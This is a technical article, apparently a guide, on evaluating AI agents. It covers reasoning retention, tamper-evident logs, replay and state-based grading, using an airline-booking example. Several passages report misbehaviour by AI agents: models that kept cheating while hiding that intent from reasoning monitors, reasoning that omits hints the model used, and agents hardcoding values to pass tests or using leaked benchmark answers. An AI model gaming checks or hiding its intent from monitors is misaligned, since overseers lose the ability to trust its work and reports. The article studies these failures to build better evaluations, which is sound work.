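OpenAI's compaction carries reasoning forward, so the missing condition in the top row is hard to build with it. The scaffold would have to summarize only the visible messages. All four conditions should use the same games, effort level and token limit, with several runs of each.

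OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for o3 and o4-mini, reports that returning reasoning items improved results on SWE-bench by about 3% with the same prompt and set-up. This comparison comes closer to isolating one setting, but the models are old and the guide gives few details. The effect may also be smaller in programming, where an agent can reread the code, than in a game where it has to remember what it learned from each move.

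### A shared harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what a fair test should hold constant. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because every model gets the same information through the same interface and has to decide what to keep. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI argues that this interface takes away the earlier reasoning its models learned to use. It trains them with that reasoning in the conversation and deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. It recommends that people who compare models use these settings too. OpenAI has an interest in settings that triple its score, but its argument is relevant to anyone who wants to know how the deployed model will behave.

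The argument for a shared interface also applies to the whole scaffold. If one provider supplies a better search tool and another a better prompt, a higher score could come from the model, the tool or the prompt. Harness-Bench found a gap between scaffolds for GLM-5.3, which makes this a serious concern. A unified framework that gives every model the same tools and prompts removes many alternative explanations.

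However, a fixed scaffold can favor one model over another. Suppose one company trains its model to keep plans in hidden reasoning and another trains its model to write everything down. A scaffold that carries over only visible notes gives both models the same text, but only the first model has to change how it works. The result shows which model does better with notes, and the ranking could reverse if the scaffold also preserved each model's hidden reasoning.

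An airline that wants to buy a support agent should test each model with the settings it will use in production, because those determine what customers get. A researcher who wants to compare models' ability to learn from the same visible information has a better reason to use a shared scaffold. The choice depends on the claim:

| Claim | Design that can support it |
|---|---|
| Model A beats model B with the same visible information | One scaffold for both, with reasoning dropped or visible notes |
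| Product A beats product B as customers would use them | Each provider's recommended reasoning and compaction settings |
| Retaining reasoning helps model A | The same model and scaffold, with only retention changed |
| Everything the agent carried forward is open to inspection | Reasoning dropped or visible notes, with no opaque compaction |

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately and labels each one. This is better than choosing one because the difference shows how much the harness affects the score. A buyer who saw only Astra's 62.7% would badly underestimate what it can do with OpenAI's features. If only the 99.9% were reported, readers might wrongly assume that Astra could score that high with any scaffold.

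For the Standard harness, the claim should also mention notes. The harness gives every model the same chance to write notes, but some models may have had far more training in writing them.

### How carried reasoning goes wrong

Reasoning can leak from one trial into the next even if the environment resets correctly. Suppose a configuration file contains the identifier of Tuesday's airline conversation, and the scaffold sends that identifier with the first request on Wednesday. B17 is back on flight 201 and the table's hash is correct, but the agent's context already includes the booking number and the fact that the customer will accept the fee. The reset can't detect this because the old conversation is stored on OpenAI's servers.

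The leak can last a long time. According to its *conversation state* guide, OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to conversation objects, which scaffolds can reuse across sessions. Unless a trial deliberately continues from a checkpoint, the harness should create a new conversation for it and block the trial from starting if the first request contains an old identifier, reasoning item or compaction item.

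If an evaluator resumes a trial after the 30-day limit, an identifier saved with the checkpoint may no longer work, even though the files and database rows are intact. If the developer has turned storage off, the identifier never works. The forum post *Requests API does not support manual context management?* describes a "not found" error after a developer sent back a reasoning item that OpenAI hadn't stored. The evaluator can save encrypted items with the checkpoint instead, but the provider must still accept them when the trial resumes.

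Changing accounts between calls can also make reasoning unusable. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe a failure in LiteLLM, software that routes requests to model providers. It spread the load across API keys that could belong to different regions or organizations. The first call in a conversation worked, but a later call failed if it carried encrypted reasoning to a different organization. In an evaluation, trials with more calls would fail more often, and the agent might appear worse at long tasks. Keeping each trial on one key and region prevents this.

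For some Claude models, if a request comes from an account that isn't linked to the one that created the reasoning, Anthropic drops the reasoning and processes the request without returning an error. An outside auditor can therefore continue a published transcript of a Claude Fable 5.2 trial without the original reasoning, perhaps without noticing. Accounts in the same parent organization are linked automatically, so testing the procedure in-house may not reveal the problem.

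Switching models can also cause earlier reasoning to be lost. Anthropic explains that on its own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5.5's thinking blocks, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. If a trial starts on Fable 5.1 and the scaffold falls back to Opus 5.5 after a refusal, Opus 5.5 continues without the earlier reasoning. The harness must therefore record the model for each call, not just for the trial.

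Companies between the evaluator and the provider can also remove reasoning. Poixe, a service that forwards requests to model providers, says it deletes reasoning items and encrypted content from requests to avoid errors about mismatched organizations. It warns that agents may become less consistent and keep changing their plans as a result. A reply in the forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed* says Cursor, a code editor, doesn't reliably return the reasoning when users supply their own API key. In both cases, the conversation continues but the score falls, so an evaluator may blame the model.

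Logs can reveal many of these losses. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* documentation recommends logging a response field that lists dropped blocks and gives the reason for each. OpenAI's interface has a similar field. For the airline agent's fifth call, the harness could write:

```
{"trial": "k7f2", "call": 5,
 "model": "gpt-6.1-sol",
 "reasoning_items_sent": 4,
 "reasoning_mode": "all_turns",
 "reasoning_removed": [{"item": 3, "reason": "organization_mismatch"}]}
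```

This still misses an intermediary that removes the items before they reach the provider, because the provider can't report dropping something it never received. On Claude models that keep earlier reasoning, that reasoning counts as input, so the number of input tokens should grow by more than the visible messages account for. The evaluator can also run a few trials directly with the provider and compare the token counts.

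The most subtle failure occurs when a fact needed for the task exists only in the hidden reasoning. Suppose a customer says, "I have to be in Oslo by six." The agent looks up three flights, works out that only flight 305 arrives in time, and offers it without giving a reason. Truncation then removes the customer's remark and the lookups. The agent can still reject a later suggestion to switch to flight 410, because it can tell from its reasoning that 410 arrives too late, unless an account change has removed that reasoning as well.

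The harness's transcript still contains the remark and the lookups, so an auditor can reconstruct the constraint but can't establish whether the agent still had it. To keep such facts available to the agent, the scaffold can include a short visible list of confirmed facts in every context, but this makes the list part of the agent under test. An evaluator who doesn't want to change the agent can instead fork some trials at the same point, remove the hidden reasoning from one copy of each, and compare the two groups' success rates. A large drop without the hidden reasoning would show that the agent depends on state that nobody outside the provider can inspect.

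### Whether graders and auditors should read reasoning

Reasoning can reveal things that actions don't. If an agent writes that it recognizes a benchmark task and remembers the published fix, an auditor has a reason to check a patch that otherwise looks normal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model look for cheating in a stronger model's programming work. The weaker model caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only the actions and outputs.

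They then used the monitor's verdict in training to penalize the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped stating its intention in the reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without such a penalty. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models on questions that included hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Both studies used older models, so their rates may not apply to current ones. They still show that reasoning with no sign of cheating doesn't prove the agent was honest.

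As of September 2026, OpenAI hides reasoning from automated graders during training so that they can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good. An evaluation doesn't normally train the model, but its scores can have a similar effect if developers choose or tune new versions to improve them.

With most commercial models, an outside auditor can read only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit the sentence that matters, and Claude's summaries are written by a different model. A grader that relied on summaries would partly measure their quality. It would also have more evidence about gpt-oss, whose full reasoning is readable, than about a model that returns empty reasoning text.

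Graders should therefore ignore reasoning and summaries, while auditors should use them as leads. If a summary from the airline trial suggests that the agent planned to charge the fee before asking, the auditor should check the order of the messages and tool calls. An agent that considered charging early but asked first has followed the policy, while one that charged first has broken it, even if it wrote in its reasoning that the customer had already agreed.

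## Recording a transcript that can be checked and replayed

To find out whether the airline agent charged the fee before the customer agreed, an auditor needs a transcript that shows both events in order and that nobody has edited since the trial. The auditor may also want to rerun the recorded actions to see whether the bookings table ends up the same. A plain chat log isn't enough because it leaves out part of what the model received and what the tools returned, and anyone with access to the file can change it.

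### What to record at each step

The harness should write one entry per step. For the airline agent's fourth action, a(3), which moves B17 to flight 305, the entry could look like this:

```
{"trial": "k7f2", "step": 3,
 "model": "gpt-6.1-sol", "served_by": "OpenAI, key eval-1",
 "request": "SHA-256 of the request file",
 "response": "SHA-256 of the response file",
 "action": {"tool": "move_booking", "booking": "B17", "flight": 305},
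 "result_full": "moved; seat 14C; baggage rules: ...",
 "result_shown": "moved",
 "errors": [{"attempt": 1, "type": "rate_limit", "waited_seconds": 2}],
 "sent": "2026-10-06T10:02:11Z", "received": "2026-10-06T10:02:16Z",
 "simulated_time": "2026-03-02T09:04:00Z",
 "tokens": {"input": 1840, "output": 96},
 "state_before": "SHA-256 of the tables in s(3)",
 "state_after": "SHA-256 of the tables in s(4)",
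 "previous": "SHA-256 of the entry for step 2"}
```

The request file holds the exact context that the scaffold sent, so an auditor doesn't have to rebuild it from earlier entries and the scaffold's rules for dropping messages. Those rules may contain the bug the auditor is looking for.

The harness keeps the raw response as well as the parsed action because the parser can be wrong. For example, the model might call `move_booking` and `charge_fee` in one response, but the scaffold might run only the first call. If the log has only the parsed action, it will look as if the model never called `charge_fee`.

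Scaffolds also shorten long tool results. If a search returns 40 flights and the scaffold passes on only the first ten, the agent may tell the customer that flight 305, which was further down the list, doesn't exist. If the transcript contains only the full result, this looks like carelessness, because nothing shows that the agent never saw the flight.

Errors and retries matter because a fault in the service can look like a wrong answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report on 21,730 agent trials across nine benchmarks. They warn that some agents neither retry nor report calls that the provider refuses because of a rate limit, and the evaluation then marks the task as failed. They also found that calls to the same model name could reach different versions of the model. Together AI put a newer version of DeepSeek R1 behind an unchanged name, and OpenRouter,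 which forwards requests to other companies, could by default serve one call at 4-bit precision and the next at 8-bit. The entry for each call should therefore name the service that answered it.

The state hashes show whether a tool call changed the environment. If `move_booking` returns "moved" but the hash is the same before and after the call, the write failed, and an auditor can see this without opening the database.

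### Keeping the log out of reach

An agent with a command line can edit or delete any log in its own workspace, so the harness should write the log from outside the environment. The harness can record most of the necessary information from there, because the model's requests and the tool calls can both pass through it.

It should also write each entry as soon as the step ends. NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide* describes a log exporter that runs inside the agent's process and holds events in memory until someone requests an export. This is convenient for debugging, but a crash before the export could lose the record of the whole trial, and a trial that crashed may be the one that most needs explaining.

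The storage should be append-only, so that the harness's account can add entries but can't change or delete them. Someone with administrator rights can still get around this. To make such edits visible, the harness includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

```
hash(0) = SHA-256(trial header)
hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n, which contains hash(n-1))
```

A toy version shows why this works. Let each new hash be the last three digits of 7 times the previous hash plus a number from the entry, starting from 17. The agent has moved B17 to flight 410 by mistake, and someone edits the log to say 305:

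| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Edited number | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup finds flight 201 | 201 | 320 | 201 | 320 |
| Agent moves B17 | 410 | 650 | 305 | 545 |
| Agent charges the fee | 40 | 590 | 40 | 855 |

If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 650. If the editor recomputes them, the chain is consistent again, but its final hash is 855 instead of 590, even though the fee entry hasn't changed. Anyone could invent an entry that brings the final hash back to 590 with the toy formula, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

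The comparison depends on keeping a copy of the last hash where the editor can't reach it. The harness can send the hash and the number of entries to a separate account at the end of each trial. It should also register all the planned trials before the run, because deleting an entire trial doesn't break any other trial's chain.

The chain can't prove that any record is true. If a bug makes the harness write that B17 started on flight 410, the chain will preserve the error. An evaluator could also invent a whole trial and hash it correctly. An outsider who suspects this needs evidence that the evaluator didn't produce, such as the provider's usage records. Replaying the actions also helps, since invented tool results may not match what the tools return.

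### Two views of the same trial

The evaluator's log can contain the trial's seed, the correct final table and the grader's notes, none of which may enter the agent's context. The safest way to keep them out is to keep two files and let the scaffold read only one, which is limited to a fixed list of permitted fields. In the sample entry, the scaffold needs `result_shown` but not `result_full`. A list of forbidden fields is riskier because a developer may add a new field and forget to list it.

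Evaluator material can reach the context in less obvious ways. A tool error may print the expected row, or a scaffold that restores dropped messages may search the wrong log. Kapoor and colleagues found such a leak in the official code of τ-bench, the airline benchmark. Its few-shot agent shows the model worked examples, which it loaded from a file that contained real test tasks. They had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before they noticed, and they discarded all the results.

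A log of exact requests makes such leaks easier to catch. The evaluator can put a long random string in every file that the agent must not see, then have the harness stop the trial if a request contains it. This catches copied files but misses an answer that leaks without the string, so the evaluator should also search the requests for distinctive parts of the expected answers.

### Storing reasoning that nobody can read

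Encrypted reasoning belongs in the evaluator's archive even though no auditor can read it, because the provider may need it to continue the trial. The label should prevent anyone from mistaking it for evidence:

```
{"type": "opaque_reasoning", "readable": false,
 "provider": "OpenAI", "model": "gpt-6.1-sol", "account": "eval-1",
 "received": "2026-10-06", "expires": "unknown",
 "hash": "SHA-256 of the block"}
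```

If the provider returned an identifier instead of a block, the harness should record the date on which the provider will delete the stored copy. If the provider gives no date, the harness should record "unknown" rather than leave the field blank or guess. A readable summary needs a separate entry that includes its author.

The hash shows that the archived block is the one the provider sent, but it gives no information about the block's contents. The evaluator can't check an encrypted block for private data, so published logs should leave the block out.

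### Inspect, Harbor and HAL

Three widely documented ways of logging agent trials serve different needs:

| | Inspect | Harbor's ATIF | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | The log of a general evaluation framework | A format for exchanging trajectories between tools | A leaderboard's traces, recorded with the monitoring tool Weave |
| What it contains | Messages, events, stored data and scores for each sample | Steps with messages, tool calls, observations and token counts | Model calls, tool calls, settings and usage, grouped by task |
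| Main advantage | Conversation and scoring in one place | Works with different agents | Many models, scaffolds and benchmarks logged the same way |

UK AISI's *Eval Logs* describes two log file types for Inspect, `.eval` and `.json`, and recommends using Inspect's own functions for both. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a program can skip parts of an `.eval` file, such as events or attachments, when it loads the samples. An auditor can therefore load only the exchanges between the model and its tools, but the full log still contains the scores, so it must stay out of the agent's environment.

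Inspect's functions can write logs as well as read them. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a recovery command that rebuilds a crashed run's log from a temporary database and can overwrite the damaged file. Evaluators should save the rebuilt log as a new file and keep the damaged one. They should also record the Inspect version, because logging code can have bugs. UK AISI's changelog lists a fix for a bug that dropped one task's sandbox events while another task was suppressing its own. Logs from versions without the fix may therefore omit sandbox events that did occur.

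Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is meant to make one record usable for debugging, visualization and training. In an implementation by the developers of the Go programming language (Go, 2026), each file has a schema version, a description of the agent and a list of steps, with an optional session identifier and notes. Harbor keeps the grader's output separate from the trajectory. Transluce, which makes the transcript-reading tool Docent, describes a Harbor trial as a directory with separate folders for the agent and the verifier.

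HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, relies on Weave to record calls to different providers in the same way. This saved Kapoor and colleagues from writing a logger for every scaffold, but it also made them dependent on Weave. One bug took months to fix, even though they had direct access to Weave's engineers.

Evaluators have to decide what to log whichever of these formats they use. Those who use ATIF should still keep the exact requests, the full tool results and the state hashes, in extra files if necessary.

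### Viewing, replaying and sampling again

People use "replay" for several activities that answer different questions:

| Activity | What runs | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the log | Neither the model nor the environment | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Replaying the actions | The environment, but not the model | Does the environment still respond in the same way? |
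| Sampling the model again | The model and usually the environment | What else might the agent have done? |

Inspect's log viewer shows message histories and scoring decisions without running anything. Readers can find a premature charge this way, but they can't establish why a trial failed. Kapoor and colleagues could see where agents ran into trouble, but not whether an agent would have succeeded without the problem or failed a few steps later anyway. To find out, they would have had to restore the environment at that point, correct the error and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget.

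Harbor can start a new run from a recorded trajectory. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* explains that an agent's own session file loads without loss, but only into the same agent. An ATIF file can be converted for use with a different agent, so both files are worth keeping. Harbor's option for loading a trajectory into a whole run doesn't work with a simulated user, so it can't be used to continue the airline conversation.

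### A replay that diverges at step 7

Suppose the airline waives the fee within 24 hours of booking. The `charge_fee` tool applies this rule itself by reading the computer's real clock. B17's owner booked at noon on October 5, and the trial took place at 10:00 the next day. The customer asked several questions, so the agent needed nine steps, numbered 0 to 8. An evaluator replays the trial on October 8:

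| Step | Recorded action | Recorded result | Result in the replay | Table hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up B17 | Flight 201, $0 | Flight 201, $0 | Same |
| 5 | Move B17 to flight 305 | Moved | Moved | Same |
| 6 | Look up B17 | Flight 305, $0 | Flight 305, $0 | Same |
| 7 | Charge the fee | Waived, $0 | Charged, $40 | Different |
| 8 | Tell the customer the change was free | Conversation ends | Conversation ends | Different |

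The other four steps are messages to the customer. The harness takes the customer's replies from the transcript instead of sampling new ones from the model that plays the customer.

At step 7, the booking is 22 hours old in the original trial and almost three days old in the replay. The replayed table ends with a 40-dollar fee, so a trial that passed now fails. The agent's closing message is also false in the replay, but this doesn't count against the agent because it was responding to the original result. The harness should report the first difference and treat any later ones as possible consequences of it.

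To test whether the clock caused the mismatches, the evaluator makes the tool read a simulated clock and sets that clock to the recorded time before every step. Setting it only at the start isn't enough, because a replay doesn't wait for the model and may finish a ten-minute trial in seconds. If every result now matches, the clock was the cause. Time-dependent values also caused most of the mismatches in Liu and Lu's AppWorld replays.

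### Trace2Eval: replay without a saved starting state

A session is much harder to replay if nobody saved its starting state. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) drew 129 tasks for testing other agents from about 20,000 anonymized sessions in which people had used coding agents in June and July 2026. The logs showed what the tools had returned, but not the users' complete folders or installed software, so agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed both.

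If the original agent opened a file before changing it, the file's earlier text is copied from the log into the rebuilt folder. If the log shows only part of a relevant file, an agent writes the rest to be consistent with that part. Another agent downloads public datasets. Software that the original agent used without first installing it belongs in the starting environment, while software installed partway through the session should appear only at that point.

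The system then runs the recorded tool calls in order. Opus 4.6 compares each new result with the recorded one and gives it a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The replay score is the average of all scored calls. Low scores show which files or packages need repair. This typically takes up to three rounds, and then a person checks the result.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt folders that human reviewers accepted | 38 of 46 (82.6%) |
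| Cases that the system could rebuild and score | 132 of 143 (92.3%) |
| Mean replay score before repairs | 0.8192 |
| Mean replay score after repairs | 0.9175 |
| Cases with a final score of at least 0.8 | 119 of 132 (90.2%) |

These results are good for environments rebuilt from logs alone, but the replay score probably overstates how close they are to the originals. If a rebuilt file contains text copied from a recorded tool result, reading that file again returns the same text. The replay also covers only the parts of the environment that the original agent used. A new agent may open a file that the first one ignored and find it missing or empty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks lacked core files even after a person had checked them.

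An average can also hide a single wrong call that matters. In the airline replay, three of the four tool calls matched. If the wrong charge scores 0, the average is 0.75, which looks suspicious. In a trial with twenty calls, the same error would leave an average of 0.95. An evaluator should also report the lowest score and compare the final states. Where possible, code should make exact comparisons instead of the judge, especially since the same model repaired the environments and judged the repairs.

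Shi and colleagues also compared the full system with a simpler version that only fixed start-up failures. With the full system, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on hard cases and fell from 0.99 to 0.93 on easy ones. They conclude that further repair can make a good reconstruction worse. This is plausible, but they defined "easy" and "hard" by the simpler version's scores, so chance alone would bring the highest scores down and the lowest up. The samples were also small, with 29 cases for the simpler version and 26 for the full one.

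### What people have found by reading transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search 2,184 of their transcripts, about a tenth of the total. Docent uses a language model (here GPT-5) to read each transcript and flag behavior that fits a written description.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, it helped find eight cases where agents came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent noticed the answer but continued without using it. On other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests.

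In the airline transcripts, the few-shot agent with the leaked examples made errors that would have cost real customers money. In one trial it refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. In another it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. The leak makes the agent's success rate meaningless, but its mistakes are still informative.

On the three other benchmarks, agents hit an obstacle in the scaffold or environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing package, in 40 to 56% of failed tasks. The 56% figure, for AssistantBench, should be read with caution because one condition for flagging a trial was that the agent had given no final answer, and such a trial was very unlikely to succeed whatever the obstacle.

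ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays with reasoning traces from the public puzzle games. The reviewers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The most frequent of the three common failures they identified was that a model understood what one action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate a container by step 4 and how to dip it in paint by step 6, but never combined the two actions.

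Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes passed a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the second level because it relied on the same misunderstanding. A score for the first level alone would have suggested that it understood the game.

Newer models have done far better on these games, so the review is now more useful as a method than as a description of what models can't do. ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 160 replays showed each failure. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard set-up, so the reviewers used a separate run that prompted it to explain its moves. Those explanations may not apply to the runs that produced its official score, because the prompt can change how a model plays.

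### How far to trust an automated reader

Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand is impractical, so most audits will depend on a model. To check Docent, Kapoor and colleagues read between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts for each of three questions and agreed with 87 to 100% of the flags. They didn't measure how many cases Docent had missed, because that would have required reading long transcripts in full.

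A reader whose flags are mostly correct can still miss most of the cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 airline transcripts contain a charge the customer didn't consent to. The reader flags 20 transcripts, 18 of them correctly. Its flags are 90% accurate, but it has found only 36% of the cases. The evaluator can estimate the misses by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If a random sample of 300 contains no cases, the rate among the unflagged transcripts is probably below 1%. The evaluator can also plant errors in copies of clean transcripts and count how many the reader finds.

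Agreement figures can also be misleading. In Trace2Eval, a model also graded finished programs against a list of quality criteria. It agreed with the reference grades on whether the work was at least partly usable 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for human annotators. Both figures may be high because most of the work was usable. For the exact grades, Shi and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.34 between the two human annotators but only 0.14 between the model and a human.

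Automated reading works best for producing a list of suspicious trials. A person should then check each flagged problem against the original entries. Some questions don't need a model. For example, code can check whether the `charge_fee` call came before the customer's first reply about the fee, although someone still has to judge whether an ambiguous reply counted as consent.

### Storage, private data and published logs

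Every request repeats most of the previous one, so saving each one in full takes far more space than saving the final conversation. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the 100 requests contain 5.05 million. The harness can avoid this by saving each message once and recording each request as a list of message hashes. Inspect has removed repeated messages from its logs in a similar way since version 0.3.206.

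Even without such savings, plain text is cheap to store. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or very roughly 10 gigabytes. Reading them costs more than storing them. Having GPT-5 read them all once would cost about $3,100 at the price Kapoor and colleagues list, $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with about $40,000 for the trials. Screenshots and virtual machine snapshots can take much more space, so an evaluator may want to keep them only for the start, the end and any step where something went wrong.

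A shorter format can reduce the number of tokens needed to read a transcript. Letta (2026), a company that sells agent software, reports that its format cut a sample of Claude Code logs from 951,115 tokens to 170,934, while ATIF cut them to 835,187. Letta's format drops encrypted reasoning and can shorten tool results, so it can serve as a reading copy but can't replace the original logs.

Published logs may also expose private data, such as a customer's name or a password in a tool result, or reveal the test's answers. Shi and colleagues had the users' consent and removed identifying details, but still didn't publish the full set of sessions. Princeton publishes HAL's complete traces encrypted, with instructions for decrypting them. The encryption keeps the answers from web crawlers, but a developer or an agent can still get them by following the instructions.

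Removing a customer's name from a finished log would break its hash chain. The harness can avoid this by putting sensitive text in separate files from the start and including only their hashes in the chain. The evaluator can then withhold a file without changing any entry. Names and booking numbers, like short seeds, are easy to guess, so each file must be hashed with its own secret salt.

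## Computing the score from the final state and the transcript

The final bookings table shows whether the airline agent completed the task, and the transcript shows whether it followed the rules while doing it, but the agent's closing message isn't evidence of either.

The agent's message matters when the task includes informing the customer. If a customer only asks what a change would cost, the reply is the whole task, so the grader should compare it with the correct answer. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents on business software, does this for tasks that ask for a list of records.

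### Four ways an airline trial can end

| Outcome | B17 at the end | Other bookings | Fee charged | State check | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flight 305, $40 | Unchanged | After consent | Pass | Pass |
| Claimed but not done | Flight 201, $0 | Unchanged | Never | Fail | Pass |
| Done with an unwanted extra change | Flight 305, $40 | B16 moved to flight 305 | After consent | Fail | Pass |
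| Done without consent | Flight 305, $40 | Unchanged | Before asking | Pass | Fail |

The agent could send the same closing message in all four trials. A grader that checked only this message would pass all of them. A grader that checked only B17's row would pass three, and one that compared the whole table would pass two. A trial should pass only if both the final-state check and the transcript check pass, but the harness should store the two results separately, because a developer fixes a failed move differently from a question the agent didn't ask.

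### Comparing the final table with the expected one

Like the reset check, this comparison has to allow for harmless details such as the time of the last change. *Agent-Diff* (2026) saves the tables before and after the trial, works out which rows the agent added, deleted or modified, and compares these changes with the expected ones. For the third outcome, the comparison could look like this:

```
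expected changes:     B17.flight       201 -> 305
                      B17.fees           0 -> 40
allowed differences:  B17.changed_at   any time during the trial
                      B17.seat         any free seat on flight 305
side effects:         every other change, in any table

found:                B17.flight       201 -> 305    expected
                      B17.fees           0 -> 40     expected
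                      B17.seat         22A -> 14C    allowed
                      B16.flight       201 -> 305    side effect: fail
```

Each difference the grader allows needs its own condition limiting it. If the grader ignored the seat column, an agent could put two passengers in one seat and still pass. When several results are correct, such as any flight that reaches Oslo by six, the evaluator can list them all or write a condition that the result must meet.

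The test for side effects is easy to leave out. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the parts of the environment that should stay the same as well as the parts that should change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, checks only the parts relevant to the task, so an agent could damage other parts and still pass.

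Comparing the initial state with the final state misses any change that the agent later reverses. If the agent moves booking B16 to flight 305 and back again, the table ends up unchanged, but B16's owner may have received two confusing emails. The environment state should therefore include outgoing mail, and the grader can also search the database's record of writes for changes to other bookings.

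### ThinkingBox-Bench

ThinkingBox-Bench grades agents on the state of the records when they finish. It has 507 tasks at five fictional organizations, in areas such as travel, retail and car insurance. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. By the end, the list must contain the request and the ticket must be marked solved with the correct resolution. An agent fails if it only tells the guest that it has added the request.

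The harness collects the final records through a tool hidden from the agent, then compares the database's hash with that of the expected database. According to the benchmark's paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), all 507 tasks rely mainly on this kind of comparison, which also detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Thirty tasks add a yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. In the hotel task, for example, a model judge decides whether the agent said that the quiet room depends on availability.

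Microsoft also shows a version of the hotel test that checks only the booking and its ticket. This version is easier to read, but it would pass an agent that also cancelled another guest's room. The hash can instead fail an agent that did the task correctly, because any difference changes it. For example, an agent that recorded the request as "Quiet room, not near the elevators" could fail unless the tools standardize the wording. A row-by-row comparison can allow for such differences.

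Microsoft ran twelve models 20 times on every task. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its trials. Microsoft then sorted the failures by their main cause, averaged across models:

| Main cause | Share of failed trials |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover | 77.5% |
| A wrong change to the records | 12.1% |
| An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply | 7.9% |
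| No attempt to make the required change | 2.5% |

These categories don't show how often agents falsely claimed success, since a false claim can accompany any of them.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

Suppose B18's ticket doesn't allow changes, and its owner asks to switch flights. The agent should look up the ticket, refuse and explain why. The correct final table matches the starting table, so an agent that does nothing also passes the state check.

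τ-bench contains many such tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stopped immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored only 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which printed all the data, passed 40% and 9.6%. It gained the extra points on tasks that look for a piece of database text in the reply.

Some later models also scored below 38%. On 50 airline tasks with one general-purpose scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues report 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort and 10% for DeepSeek R1. The average is hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored lower than an idle program but isn't less useful than one, because an idle program can never change a booking. Evaluators should therefore report tasks that require a change separately from those that require a refusal.

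For a refusal task, the grader should also check that the agent told the customer the correct reason. The evaluator can add a twin task in which the ticket allows the change, and give credit only if the agent passes both. An agent that does nothing, or that changes every ticket, then gets no credit. Pair scores will usually be lower than single-task scores, so the two aren't comparable.

An agent may also do nothing because the conversation ends before it can act. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, and that some trials passed only because the agent had no chance to act. The harness should flag any trial that ends this way.

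### When the check rejects correct work

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within days. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the developers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives the intermediate score:

| Scaffold and grading | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
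| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42% | |
| Claude Code, original grading | 78% | 36 points |
| Claude Code, with 8 tasks regraded by hand and 1 removed | 95% | 17 points |

The scaffold change therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. It didn't help every model. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The post gives no corrected score for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, so the grading fixes might have added more or less than 17 points with that scaffold.

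Some of the grading errors came from the way the benchmark set its tolerances. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should usually fall. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991. A minimum tolerance would prevent this:

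```
accept if |answer - expected| <= max(half the interval's width, rounding tolerance)
```

The instructions should state the required precision. The airline fee needs no tolerance, because 39.99 dollars is simply wrong.

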